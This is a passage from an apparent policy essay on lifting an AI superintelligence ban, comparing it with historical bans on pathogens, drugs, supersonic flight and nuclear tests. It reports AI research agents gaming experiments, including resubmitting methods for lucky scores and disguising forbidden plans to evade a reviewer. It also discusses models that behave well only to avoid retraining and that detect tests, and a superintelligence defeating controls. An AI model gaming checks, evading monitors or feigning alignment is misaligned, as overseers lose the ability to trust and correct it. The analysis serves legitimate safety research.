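Here *D* is the total gap in general ability, *n* is the number of equal steps, and *a* is the overseer's advantage over an opponent with the same general ability. The following figures show the chance of success for a gap of 800 points.

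| Overseer's advantage (*a*) | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

Raising a compute limit in small steps can turn an even chance of successful oversight into a good one if overseers have a large advantage over systems of their own level. If they have no advantage, small steps make matters worse, because each one adds another chance to fail. Gradual increases are therefore safer only if overseers would beat a system of their own level most of the time. Researchers would have to establish that before relying on it, and they could at least begin to do so with permitted systems.

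### What a trend can show about the next step

Researchers have to extend a trend to use any of these results as evidence about the target system, and Engels and colleagues explain how that can go wrong. They expect skill at a task to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some threshold, extra ability makes no difference, just as no toddler wins at chess. Above it, skill rises steadily. Eventually it levels off, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They found this pattern in a simple counting game that models played by writing programs. The weakest models did equally badly, stronger ones did better, and the best discovered the winning strategy and could improve no further.

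Tests on permitted systems could miss a threshold of general ability above which systems get better at some form of deception. Suppose every permitted system is below such a threshold, and the overseers are 300 Elo points ahead of each one at the relevant task, so they win 85% of the time. This flat trend would look safe, and the data would be the same if there were no threshold. But if the threshold lies just above the strongest permitted system, and each further point of general ability adds two points of skill at deception, a system 300 points past the threshold would gain 600 points of skill and beat the same overseers 85% of the time.

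Extrapolating a trend can also give too pessimistic a forecast. If deception works like noughts and crosses, and the permitted systems are already close to the best possible play, a superintelligence would do little better. Researchers therefore need to know which phase of the trend they are observing, as well as its direction. They might work this out from theory in a game as simple as counting to 21, but nobody has a comparable theory of deception.

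A record of successful predictions would help, but it would have to be very long. Under the rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no opinion about the odds, a method that has worked at *n* successive levels of capability has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of failing at the next. After eight successes, that chance is 10%. Reducing it to 1% takes 98 successes, and AI has not passed through 98 distinct levels of capability. Researchers who understood why a method worked could be confident much sooner. Without that understanding, the formula may even understate the risk, since it treats the next level as no different from the earlier ones.

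Chen and colleagues propose making better use of the existing record by training a model to forecast the failures of each generation of AI using only what people knew about the generation before. Researchers could start now and continue under a ban. They could pretend that a ban began in 2024, study only models from before then, and check their predictions against the models of 2026. Premise 2 would look stronger if they missed important failures, but if they predicted nearly all of them, a government would have some reason to trust their forecast for a small rise in the limit.

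However, a ban would leave researchers with no new generations of models to forecast. They could keep refining their methods on past models, but they would increasingly be fitting their forecasts to answers they already knew. Each rise in the limit would provide one new test.

### Permitted models as researchers

Permitted systems can also do alignment research themselves. This could matter as much as studying them, because automated researchers can work on many problems at once. Carlsmith treats making room for automated alignment research as the key goal of restraint. He points out that a ban designed for this would have to provide enough computing power and access to models capable of the work.

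Part of his reason is that he doubts a ban could last for decades. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up with the paused leaders in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A ban would probably slow this progress, but research on algorithms would be much harder for governments to monitor than large collections of chips. If the ban lasts only a few years, human researchers may not be able to do the necessary alignment research fast enough.

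The experiment by Chen and colleagues is some of the best evidence on whether AIs could help as researchers. For each of the ten failures, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents then proposed training methods, wrote each one up as a short paper before seeing any results, and shared their findings on a forum. Each method had to improve a model on three to five safety benchmarks without significantly worsening its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a more capable model or training on the benchmarks, and another AI checked their code for violations.

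The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The researchers also asked 28 people, with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the conditions favoured the AI, because each person had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with humans choosing what to measure and AI searching for methods that people can then refine.

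The agents mostly recombined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier human work. The agents seemed to do worse without the literature survey, although the researchers tested this only once. When a judge accepted only unusual proposals, the agents found more original methods, which did much better in audits for power-seeking but worse in audits for sycophancy. So the agents have shown little sign yet that they could supply the new ideas that aligning superintelligence might require.

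In a test closer to the task that matters for a ban, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally provides. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best set contained only about 2,400 examples, while published training recipes for other models use at least a hundred times as many.

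This result shows that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but the two were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Sonnet was also working to improve the score on the Petri audit, and the researchers used the same kind of audit to judge the result. The earlier experiments on small models had kept the measure being improved separate from the one used to judge the result. The Petri score covers only the ten failures, so a model that nearly matched Opus on it could still be less aligned in other respects.

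Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The researchers reported none of these methods, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. But Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that did try could tamper with the scoring or choose which results to show, and the low rate would then be much less reassuring.

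The most serious limitation is the choice of problems. The researchers picked failures that public benchmarks can measure, partly so that no human has to judge whether a fix worked. They contrast these with problems such as supervising an AI that is more capable than its overseers, where nobody has a reliable score and an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Determining whether an alignment method will work on superintelligence is a problem of this second kind. Automated researchers could quickly raise confidence that a method works on permitted systems without doing much to show that the results transfer to superintelligence.

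Scher and colleagues object to relying on automated research for two reasons. First, the early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and building more capable ones would mean taking more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. Second, the early systems may not be trustworthy. People would need either systems that sincerely tried to help or ways of getting useful work out of systems that did not. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely on their face, and that it would be hard to justify confidence in either. They concede that automation might work if AI companies had a detailed plan and acted far more cautiously than they do now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble.

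Their first objection is the bootstrapping problem in another form. If only a forbidden system could do the research, automation cannot end the deadlock. The experiments suggest that permitted systems can already do part of the work, but nobody has shown that they can do the decisive part.

The second objection depends on how easily people can check the results. A dishonest researcher can produce a proof that others verify, or a training method that anyone can test on another model. Trusting such a researcher's opinion that a superintelligence will be safe is much more dangerous. So a ban could sensibly permit automated research without counting an AI's own assurances as evidence for ending the ban. People would have to do more of the checking, which would slow the work, but Carlsmith's argument about speed would still apply to the rest of the research.

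### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general reason to doubt that practice on permitted systems could ever be enough. They argue that researchers can learn by trial and error only while humanity can survive the errors. Eventually researchers must apply what they learn to a system whose failure humanity could not survive, and their methods have to work the first time. Engels and colleagues likewise write that there may be only one chance to control or align the first superhuman systems.

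More practice does not remove the difficulty. Imagine one model that behaves well because it has the aims its developers intended, and another that behaves well because it would otherwise be caught and retrained. While both are weak, they act alike, so every test they pass fits both explanations. Similarly, the seller in the earlier example cannot tell which demand curve is right while charging the one price at which the two agree. The models' behaviour would diverge only once the second could get away with misbehaving, and by then it might be too late to learn from the difference.

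Researchers can create false opportunities by persuading a weak model that nobody is watching, or that it could escape, and observing what it does. If the model misbehaves, they learn something important without any harm being done. If it behaves well, though, it may have recognised the test. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made their larger models, including Opus, more likely to recognise a test. That precaution gets harder to apply as models become more perceptive, so false opportunities are most informative for systems weak enough to fool. These tests can rule out some bad methods before anyone tries them on the target system, but they cannot show that the remaining methods will work.

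Another reply is that the point of no return can move, because whether a failure is survivable depends on the system's surroundings as well as its abilities. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile, for example by having trusted models monitor it. Better control would let researchers survive failures by more capable systems, and so practise on systems closer to the target. This would narrow the gap their results have to cross but probably not close it, since a sufficiently capable superintelligence could presumably defeat any controls people had designed.

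Carlsmith also favours ending a ban gradually, with restraint at every new level of capability and a new decision before each step. If the steps are small, the first dangerous system will closely resemble one that researchers have already studied, so its failure should be less surprising. But every step past the point of no return could be fatal. Engels and colleagues show how quickly such risks add up when they are independent. With a 5% chance of losing control at each step, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 steps. Gradual progress therefore helps only if each step is much safer than a single leap would be.

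The difficulty also applies to enhancing human intelligence, the alternative that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, and he doubts that a ban would last that long. He also notes that the enhanced researchers might eventually have to work on real AI systems, and they too would have to make a first attempt with evidence only from weaker systems. They might draw better conclusions from that evidence than people can today, which might make a single attempt a reasonable risk. If so, the evidence could already be more informative than its critics think, and part of what researchers lack today would be the understanding to interpret it.

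## How have bans in other fields dealt with the research they needed?

People who halted dangerous research in the past sometimes needed results from that research to decide when to resume it. Versions of this problem arose with recombinant DNA, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, illegal drugs, supersonic flight over land, and nuclear test explosions. These mostly American cases differ in what the rule forbade, what evidence could justify relaxing it, who could produce that evidence, and what ended the rule or kept it in place.

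### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee wanted scientists to wait until they had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The request had no legal force, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

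The committee's condition offered two ways to end the moratorium, and the second did not require anyone to know how dangerous the molecules were. This mattered when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, because they faced something very like premise 2. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the answers about the hazards would ultimately have to come from the experiments that people feared. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later asked how anyone could have found out the truth without experimenting and taking at least a small risk.

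The scientists dealt with this problem by relying on containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted "biological containment", which means working with microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Combined with physical barriers, this let scientists prepare for a serious hazard without first finding out whether there was one. On the last morning of the meeting, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". The pause had lasted seven months, and the participants still wanted scientists to defer some experiments.

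Some research remained restricted after the moratorium ended. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Talbot (1983) writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was equivalent to a hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

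Few laboratories had high containment, so the rules also slowed the research that could have shown whether the rules were necessary. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in July 1975 and had to administer them, writes in his memoir that the scheme adopted at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

NIH ran one direct test of the danger. Two of its scientists, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria. They then gave the bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. This came close to the scenario that had worried Berg's committee, with mice in place of people. Mice that ate the live bacteria did not become infected.

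Martin and Rowe published their results in 1979, however, after NIH had first relaxed its rules in December 1978. That revision drew on other evidence. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts had agreed that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, is harmless and that recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. Earlier, at Asilomar, two British scientists had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids (small loops of DNA) to other gut bacteria. According to Fredrickson, the debate there moved too fast for people to reflect on such findings. Talbot attributes some, but not all, of the support for relaxing the rules to experiments that NIH later funded to measure the risks.

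Scientists could therefore learn much of what they needed to know from organisms that nobody had banned. They had good reason to expect those results to apply to the banned organisms too, because the two were almost identical. According to Talbot, the foreign DNA in such an experiment usually adds less than a thousandth to a bacterium's own DNA. Even so, experts took several years to agree that this small addition could not make K-12 dangerous.

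LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on NIH's advisory committee, thinks the main problem between 1976 and 1978 may have been the lack of a clear procedure for revising the guidelines, more than their strictness. He suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that, without such a procedure, a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to violate them. The 1978 version allowed anyone to propose a change, which the committee then had to consider at an open meeting. NIH then amended the rules about every three months. Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed the field by two or three years at most. The MIRI draft also has a procedure for revising its compute limits.

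Local politics could also have stopped the work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to recombinant DNA research at the P3 and P4 containment levels at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about the subject. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. The board is one example of how a government might seek the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

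### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of the controversy is about experiments that might help a pathogen spread or cause worse disease. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since let ten of them continue.

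The government had promised to end this pause once it had a new policy, a condition it could meet without anyone showing that the experiments were safe. It commissioned an analysis of risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, and asked an advisory board for recommendations. Gryphon's analysts used data on past accidents and epidemics to estimate how often viruses might escape and how far they might spread. Nobody had to create an enhanced virus for this, because laboratories handling ordinary pathogens have accidents too. Officials then adopted a procedure for reviewing risky projects one by one, and funding resumed.

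The restrictions that began in 2025 are harder to escape. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a new oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required the government's science policy office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The office missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the replacement as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

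The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. Research that could *potentially* have such a result is in a separate category, which agencies may fund only after an independent body reviews it and confirms that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

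Researchers applying for this review must submit a plan to reduce the risks, including changes that keep their experiments outside the forbidden category. Under the policy's definitions, this is not a plan for carrying out the dangerous work. So, unlike at Asilomar, better containment does not earn permission for a forbidden experiment. A faster review is available in emergencies and for national security, but it applies to the potentially dangerous category. However, a footnote allows the benefits of research towards vaccines and treatments to be weighed against the possible harm, which may give reviewers some discretion.

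The science policy office must review the policy at least every four years, taking account of new risks and of problems in carrying it out, but the policy contains no criterion for lifting the ban. That is consistent with its stated rationale that the possible benefits of some research do not outweigh its risks and that nobody should do it under any circumstances. A government that believes this doesn't have a bootstrapping problem, because it isn't waiting for evidence, and scientists who disagree have few ways to change its mind by experiment. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would impede the country's response to infectious disease.

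Theoretical work remains mostly legal. Researchers may develop computational models and design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign institution or person on a government list is involved. The policy applies once they propose to make what they have designed. The ban also covers only federal funding, and according to the policy, stopping such research everywhere in the United States would take further legislation.

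Even research that the new policy might permit is on hold. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that everything identified as potentially dangerous stays paused until NIH has set its own requirements. Federal agencies have until 18 October 2026 to create the independent review body and until January 2027 to finish other parts of the system. For now, the delay is due to unfinished administrative work rather than a lack of evidence. Exceptions to an AI ban could be delayed in the same way. Nobody could use the exceptions in the MIRI draft until its technical body had staff, procedures and enough agreement among its members to grant approval.

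### Schedule I drugs

American drug law has come close to deadlock. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety under medical supervision. To move a drug to a less restrictive schedule, its supporters normally have to show that it has an accepted medical use. From 1992 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) took this to require, among other things, adequate and well-controlled studies of whether the drug works, but Schedule I status made such studies much harder to do.

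US law has always allowed some research on Schedule I drugs, but scientists need a special DEA registration, a protocol that federal health officials have reviewed, and secure storage. Cannabis was also hard for researchers to get. For about fifty years, until 2021, the only legal domestic source for research was a farm at the University of Mississippi under contract to the federal government. From 1999 to 2015, cannabis studies without federal funding needed an additional review. When the DEA refused to reschedule cannabis in 2016, it cited the lack of adequate studies.

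Researchers still managed to gather some evidence on banned drugs. GW Pharmaceuticals grew its own cannabis in the United Kingdom and ran controlled trials of a purified ingredient, cannabidiol, in people with severe childhood epilepsy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug as Epidiolex in 2018, and the DEA put it in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule, but the cannabis plant stayed in Schedule I. Researchers have also run large trials of MDMA and psilocybin, both Schedule I drugs, although in 2024 the FDA declined to approve MDMA as a treatment and asked for another trial. In 2022 Congress passed a law to speed up approvals for cannabis research and expand the supply of cannabis for it.

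The bigger change for cannabis was in the test for accepted medical use. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III, after considering whether doctors and other licensed practitioners already had widespread experience with its medical use and whether some credible scientific evidence supported that use. It counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend cannabis across 43 states and other jurisdictions. In 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers agreed that the DEA's older test was too narrow, and the department then proposed the move. The hearings stalled, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete the process as quickly as the law allowed.

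Much of the evidence that counted under the new test came from patients and practitioners in states that permitted what federal law still prohibited. Widespread violation of federal law had produced evidence that licensed research had not. The equivalent for AI would be a country or company that built a superintelligence in defiance of the ban and survived, and no government could sensibly plan to learn that way.

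### Supersonic flight over land

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make more than 1,200 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

The FAA's rule allowed special authorisations for test flights, including flights to measure a sonic boom or develop ways to reduce it. From the start, then, it allowed the research most likely to make the ban unnecessary. An operator could also get permission by showing that no measurable boom would reach the ground. But the rule set no standard for a boom that was quiet but still measurable, so a company might spend billions on a quieter aircraft, prove that it worked, and still have no right to fly it at full speed across the country. That probably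 helps explain why the ban lasted more than fifty years with so little use of the exemption.

NASA, the US space agency, eventually paid for much of the missing research. Lockheed Martin built the agency an experimental aircraft, the X-59, whose shape should reduce the sonic boom to a soft thump. NASA planned to fly it over American towns, ask residents about the noise and give the results to regulators, who could use them to set a limit on noise instead of speed. The X-59 first flew in October 2025.

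By then President Trump had already ordered the FAA, in June 2025, to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard within 180 days. Licensed research had provided some support for the repeal. In January 2025 a small test aircraft from Boom Supersonic had broken the sound barrier over California, and the company reported that no boom had reached the ground. But the order came before NASA had asked any residents about the X-59.

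### Nuclear test explosions

The United States conducted its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992. Congress then passed a law that paused testing for nine months but made an unusually explicit allowance for research. After the pause, the law permitted up to 15 more tests over about three years, mainly to make weapons safer. It banned tests after September 1996 unless another country conducted one. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993 and never used the allowance. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, so the halt has continued largely as a matter of policy.

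The government still wanted to know whether its ageing weapons would work, so it set up the stockpile stewardship programme, which replaced full tests with simulations and partial experiments. Scientists at the weapons laboratories model explosions on supercomputers and use powerful lasers to study matter under conditions similar to those in an explosion. They also compress plutonium with conventional explosives in "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories' directors report each year on whether the country needs to resume explosive testing, and for about three decades they have found no technical need to.

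Stockpile stewardship is perhaps the best example of a substitute for a banned test, but it depends heavily on earlier tests. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and its scientists check their simulations against the records. The weapons in the stockpile are also based on tested designs. Scientists should have less confidence in a simulation the further a design departs from those that were tested, and a country that had never tested a weapon could not get the same assurance from the same computers. Alignment researchers are closer to that country's position, because they have records of many weaker AI systems but none of a superintelligence.

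The halt is still a political choice. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

### Did evidence decide when the bans ended?

| Case | What the rule forbade | Evidence needed to relax it | Who could produce it | What ended or kept the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
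| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists doing other work | Scientists voted to resume under containment |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | New federal funding for certain virus experiments | A review of risks and benefits | Consultants and advisers; projects with exceptions | Officials adopted case-by-case review |
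| Gain-of-function ban, from 2025 | Federal funding of "dangerous" experiments | None specified | Computational researchers; others only outside the ban | The government considers the risks unjustified |
| Cannabis in Schedule I | Use outside licensed research | Proof of accepted medical use | Registered researchers with a legal supply | Officials changed the test; a 2025 order told them to finish rescheduling |
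| Supersonic flight, from 1973 | Civil flight above the speed of sound over land | No standard for quiet booms | Operators with special authorisations | A 2025 order told the FAA to repeal it |
| Nuclear tests, from 1992 | Explosive tests | A technical need to test, or a foreign test under the 1992 law | Weapons laboratories | Substitutes satisfied officials; presidents kept the halt |

Most of these rules exempted research from the beginning. The recombinant DNA moratorium had no exemption for the experiments it covered, but it was short. An exemption did not guarantee that anyone would produce the evidence. Cannabis researchers had permission but not an adequate supply, aircraft companies could run tests but had no assurance that a good result would change the rule, and Clinton never conducted the nuclear tests that Congress had allowed. To avoid the bootstrapping problem, the drafters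 of an AI ban would have to permit the research, provide the computing power and the staff to supervise its use, and say in advance what a successful result would change.

Substitutes gave the most useful evidence when they closely resembled the forbidden thing. E. coli K-12 with a foreign gene is still nearly all K-12, and an ageing warhead is nearly the same as the design that scientists tested decades ago. When the resemblance was weaker, people had to do the forbidden thing on a small scale. Nobody could learn from subsonic flights how a quiet sonic boom sounds to a sleeping town, or find out whether cannabidiol prevents seizures without giving it to patients. Raising an AI compute limit in small steps might be like adding a gene to K-12, as long as no step suddenly changed what the system could do, but going from today's models to superintelligence looks much less like adding a gene.

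Politics often decided when restrictions were eased. The later relaxation of the recombinant DNA guidelines and the approval of Epidiolex followed the evidence fairly closely. But the Asilomar scientists resumed work before measuring the hazard, federal officials lowered the standard of proof for cannabis, and Trump ordered the end of the supersonic ban before the main study had begun. These cases are evidence against premise 1 as a prediction of what governments will do.

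Even so, a ban may not end at a sensible time. The supersonic and cannabis rules lasted for half a century, and then presidents who wanted quick results pushed to change them. An AI ban could likewise remain in force for decades while researchers lacked the means to satisfy its condition, and then end because a new leader disliked it. These five cases were selected because they raise this problem, so they cannot show how often that happens, but they give reason to doubt that a ban will stay in place just because it blocks the research needed to lift it.

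### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these experiments could go wrong and do only limited harm. A loud sonic boom breaks windows, a bad drug trial harms the people who took part, and a failed subcritical experiment might contaminate a laboratory. In each case people can investigate, change the rules and try again, which makes Wildavsky's trial and error workable. A containment failure with superintelligence might leave nobody able to do that.

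The bacteria and warheads under test also could not recognise a test and behave differently during it. When Martin and Rowe's mice stayed healthy, the experimenters had to worry about chance and about the difference between mice and people, but not about whether the microbes had deceived them. A false pass is a much greater danger with an AI that can tell when people are testing it.

These restrictions were also easier to enforce. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 belonged to a small community that largely depended on public funding, and the American rules on pathogens still work mainly by withholding money. Neither approach would stop a rich company or a rival government from training an AI. A worldwide AI ban would need much stronger enforcement, which would probably make it harder for honest researchers to work around a badly written rule.

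Of the five fields, gain-of-function research is the most like AI in the harm a single accident could do, since an escaped virus could kill millions of people far from the laboratory. Its rule now also leaves the least room for experiments. From 2014 to 2017, officials could grant exceptions for the paused experiments when they considered the need urgent. Since 2026 they have not been able to do this for research that meets the new definition, and evidence that laboratories are safe would not change that unless the government rewrote the policy. If governments came to fear superintelligence as much as supporters of a ban do, they might treat research on it the same way.

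## Could a few licensed projects do the forbidden research?

Governments could ban superintelligence research but license one project, or a few, to do it. Premise 3, that the ban forbids building the target system or anything close to it, would then be false for the licence holders, who could gather the evidence needed to lift the ban. The international regimes for chemical weapons and smallpox already work somewhat like this.

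### Chemical weapons by the kilogram

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to make or keep chemical weapons. The agents it restricts most, such as sarin and mustard gas, are on a list called Schedule 1. The *Annexure on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, gives one criterion for listing a chemical there as having "little or no use" for permitted purposes. But some of these chemicals do have permitted uses, and armies, for instance, need small amounts of nerve agent to test masks and antidotes.

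The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to make these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The state may never hold more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within that limit, the rules for each site depend on how much it makes.

| Site | Yearly limit | Permitted purposes | International oversight |
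|---|---|---|---|
| One main "small-scale" facility | The national tonne | All four | Declarations and inspections |
| One additional facility | 10 kg | Protective | Declarations and inspections |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Declarations and inspections |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | None under these rules |

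A state must describe a new main facility at least 180 days before it opens, including its exact location, equipment and layout. It must also agree inspection procedures with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. Every year the state reports what the facility made, used and stored, and forecasts what it will make next. Inspectors compare these figures with what they find and with readings from instruments on the site. The facility would also be poorly suited to making an arsenal, because no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the larger vessels together may hold no more than 500.

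States can revise the regime. They amended the list of chemicals for the first time in 2019, adding three families and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). They have also loosened a rule that hindered medical use. A state normally gives 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, but it may send up to 5 milligrams of the toxin saxitoxin for medical use with notice on the day of shipment.

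The convention shows that rival states can tolerate exempt work at declared sites for decades. It gives less support for exempting AI research, because its limits are on quantity. A hundred grams of sarin could kill many people, but it can't multiply, whereas anyone with enough chips can turn one copy of an AI model into thousands. The exempt chemical research is also meant to protect people while the ban continues, and no one expects it to end the ban.

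### Smallpox at two laboratories

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). Now that it has been eradicated, only two institutions may keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state research centre in Siberia. The virus can multiply, which makes this a closer comparison with AI.

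According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), scientists need WHO's permission to experiment on live virus, and must work in the maximum-containment laboratory at one of the two sites. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make live virus from its DNA, and no laboratory outside those sites may hold more than 20% of its genome. An advisory committee reviews the research, which consisted of ten projects in 2018. *Smallpox eradication* (2002), a resolution of WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, requires the work to have a defined outcome and a time limit, and requires WHO to make the results available to every member state.

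The research has produced useful results. In 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. WHO (2022) reports the approval of a second, brincidofovir, and notes that work on smallpox may also help control the related disease now called mpox.

But the exemption has lasted much longer than governments intended. In 1996 they decided to destroy the virus in June 1999. When that date came, they let the laboratories keep it until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). In 2002 they dropped the deadline and said they would set a new one when research had progressed far enough for them to agree on it. CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* describes how they put off the decision for another three years in 2011. The United States had wanted at least five, and several countries, most of them developing, had wanted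 to destroy the virus immediately. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus. The next review is due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

The reasons for keeping the virus have changed too. In 2018 most of the committee thought live virus was not needed to develop vaccines, beyond studies already approved, and members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. Most still wanted it for drug research, especially for a second drug that worked differently from the first. By late 2021 that drug existed, and the committee noted that the programme was meeting its objectives. The research continued anyway, partly to help with mpox. The People's Health Movement, a campaign group, had complained years earlier in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the exempt research was growing, when a 2011 review implied that it should be shrinking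 towards zero.

There was also a reasonable argument for delaying the destruction of the known smallpox stocks. Scientists had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, so destroying the stocks would no longer rule out the return of smallpox. New technology can weaken an AI ban in the same way, by letting outsiders make what only the licence holder is supposed to have.

WHO is supposed to inspect each site every two years, but its *Biosafety inspection reports* list no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic delayed one inspection, which WHO then planned for December 2021. Inspecting declared sites also can't reveal undeclared ones. In 2014, 16 old vials were found at another American facility, and six contained live smallpox virus.

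The smallpox rules avoid the hardest part of licensing AI research because they keep the hazard roughly constant. Doctors knew how smallpox spread and had a vaccine long before anyone restricted the virus to two laboratories. Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that the committee once voted to let scientists add a fluorescent marker to the virus to speed up drug tests. However, the rules as revised in 2016 prohibit genetic engineering. An AI licence would have to let researchers create a system more capable than any that people have studied, which is much riskier.

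### Proposals for AI

The joint project that Barnett and Scher would consider exempting from a halt might resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory. They leave open which precautions it would need and how several governments could share control of it democratically.

Finke considers relaxing a ban once a single global project has been created. Competing companies may want to spend more on safety but fear that a rival would overtake them. A single project would have no rivals, and governments could keep everyone else under the original limits. It would also be easy to verify that the project existed. But a new organisation would only help people work on the risks. It would still have to decide when to build a more capable system, which the condition for relaxing the ban was supposed to settle. The global project that Scher and colleagues suggest would face the same decision if it began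 before governments lifted the ban.

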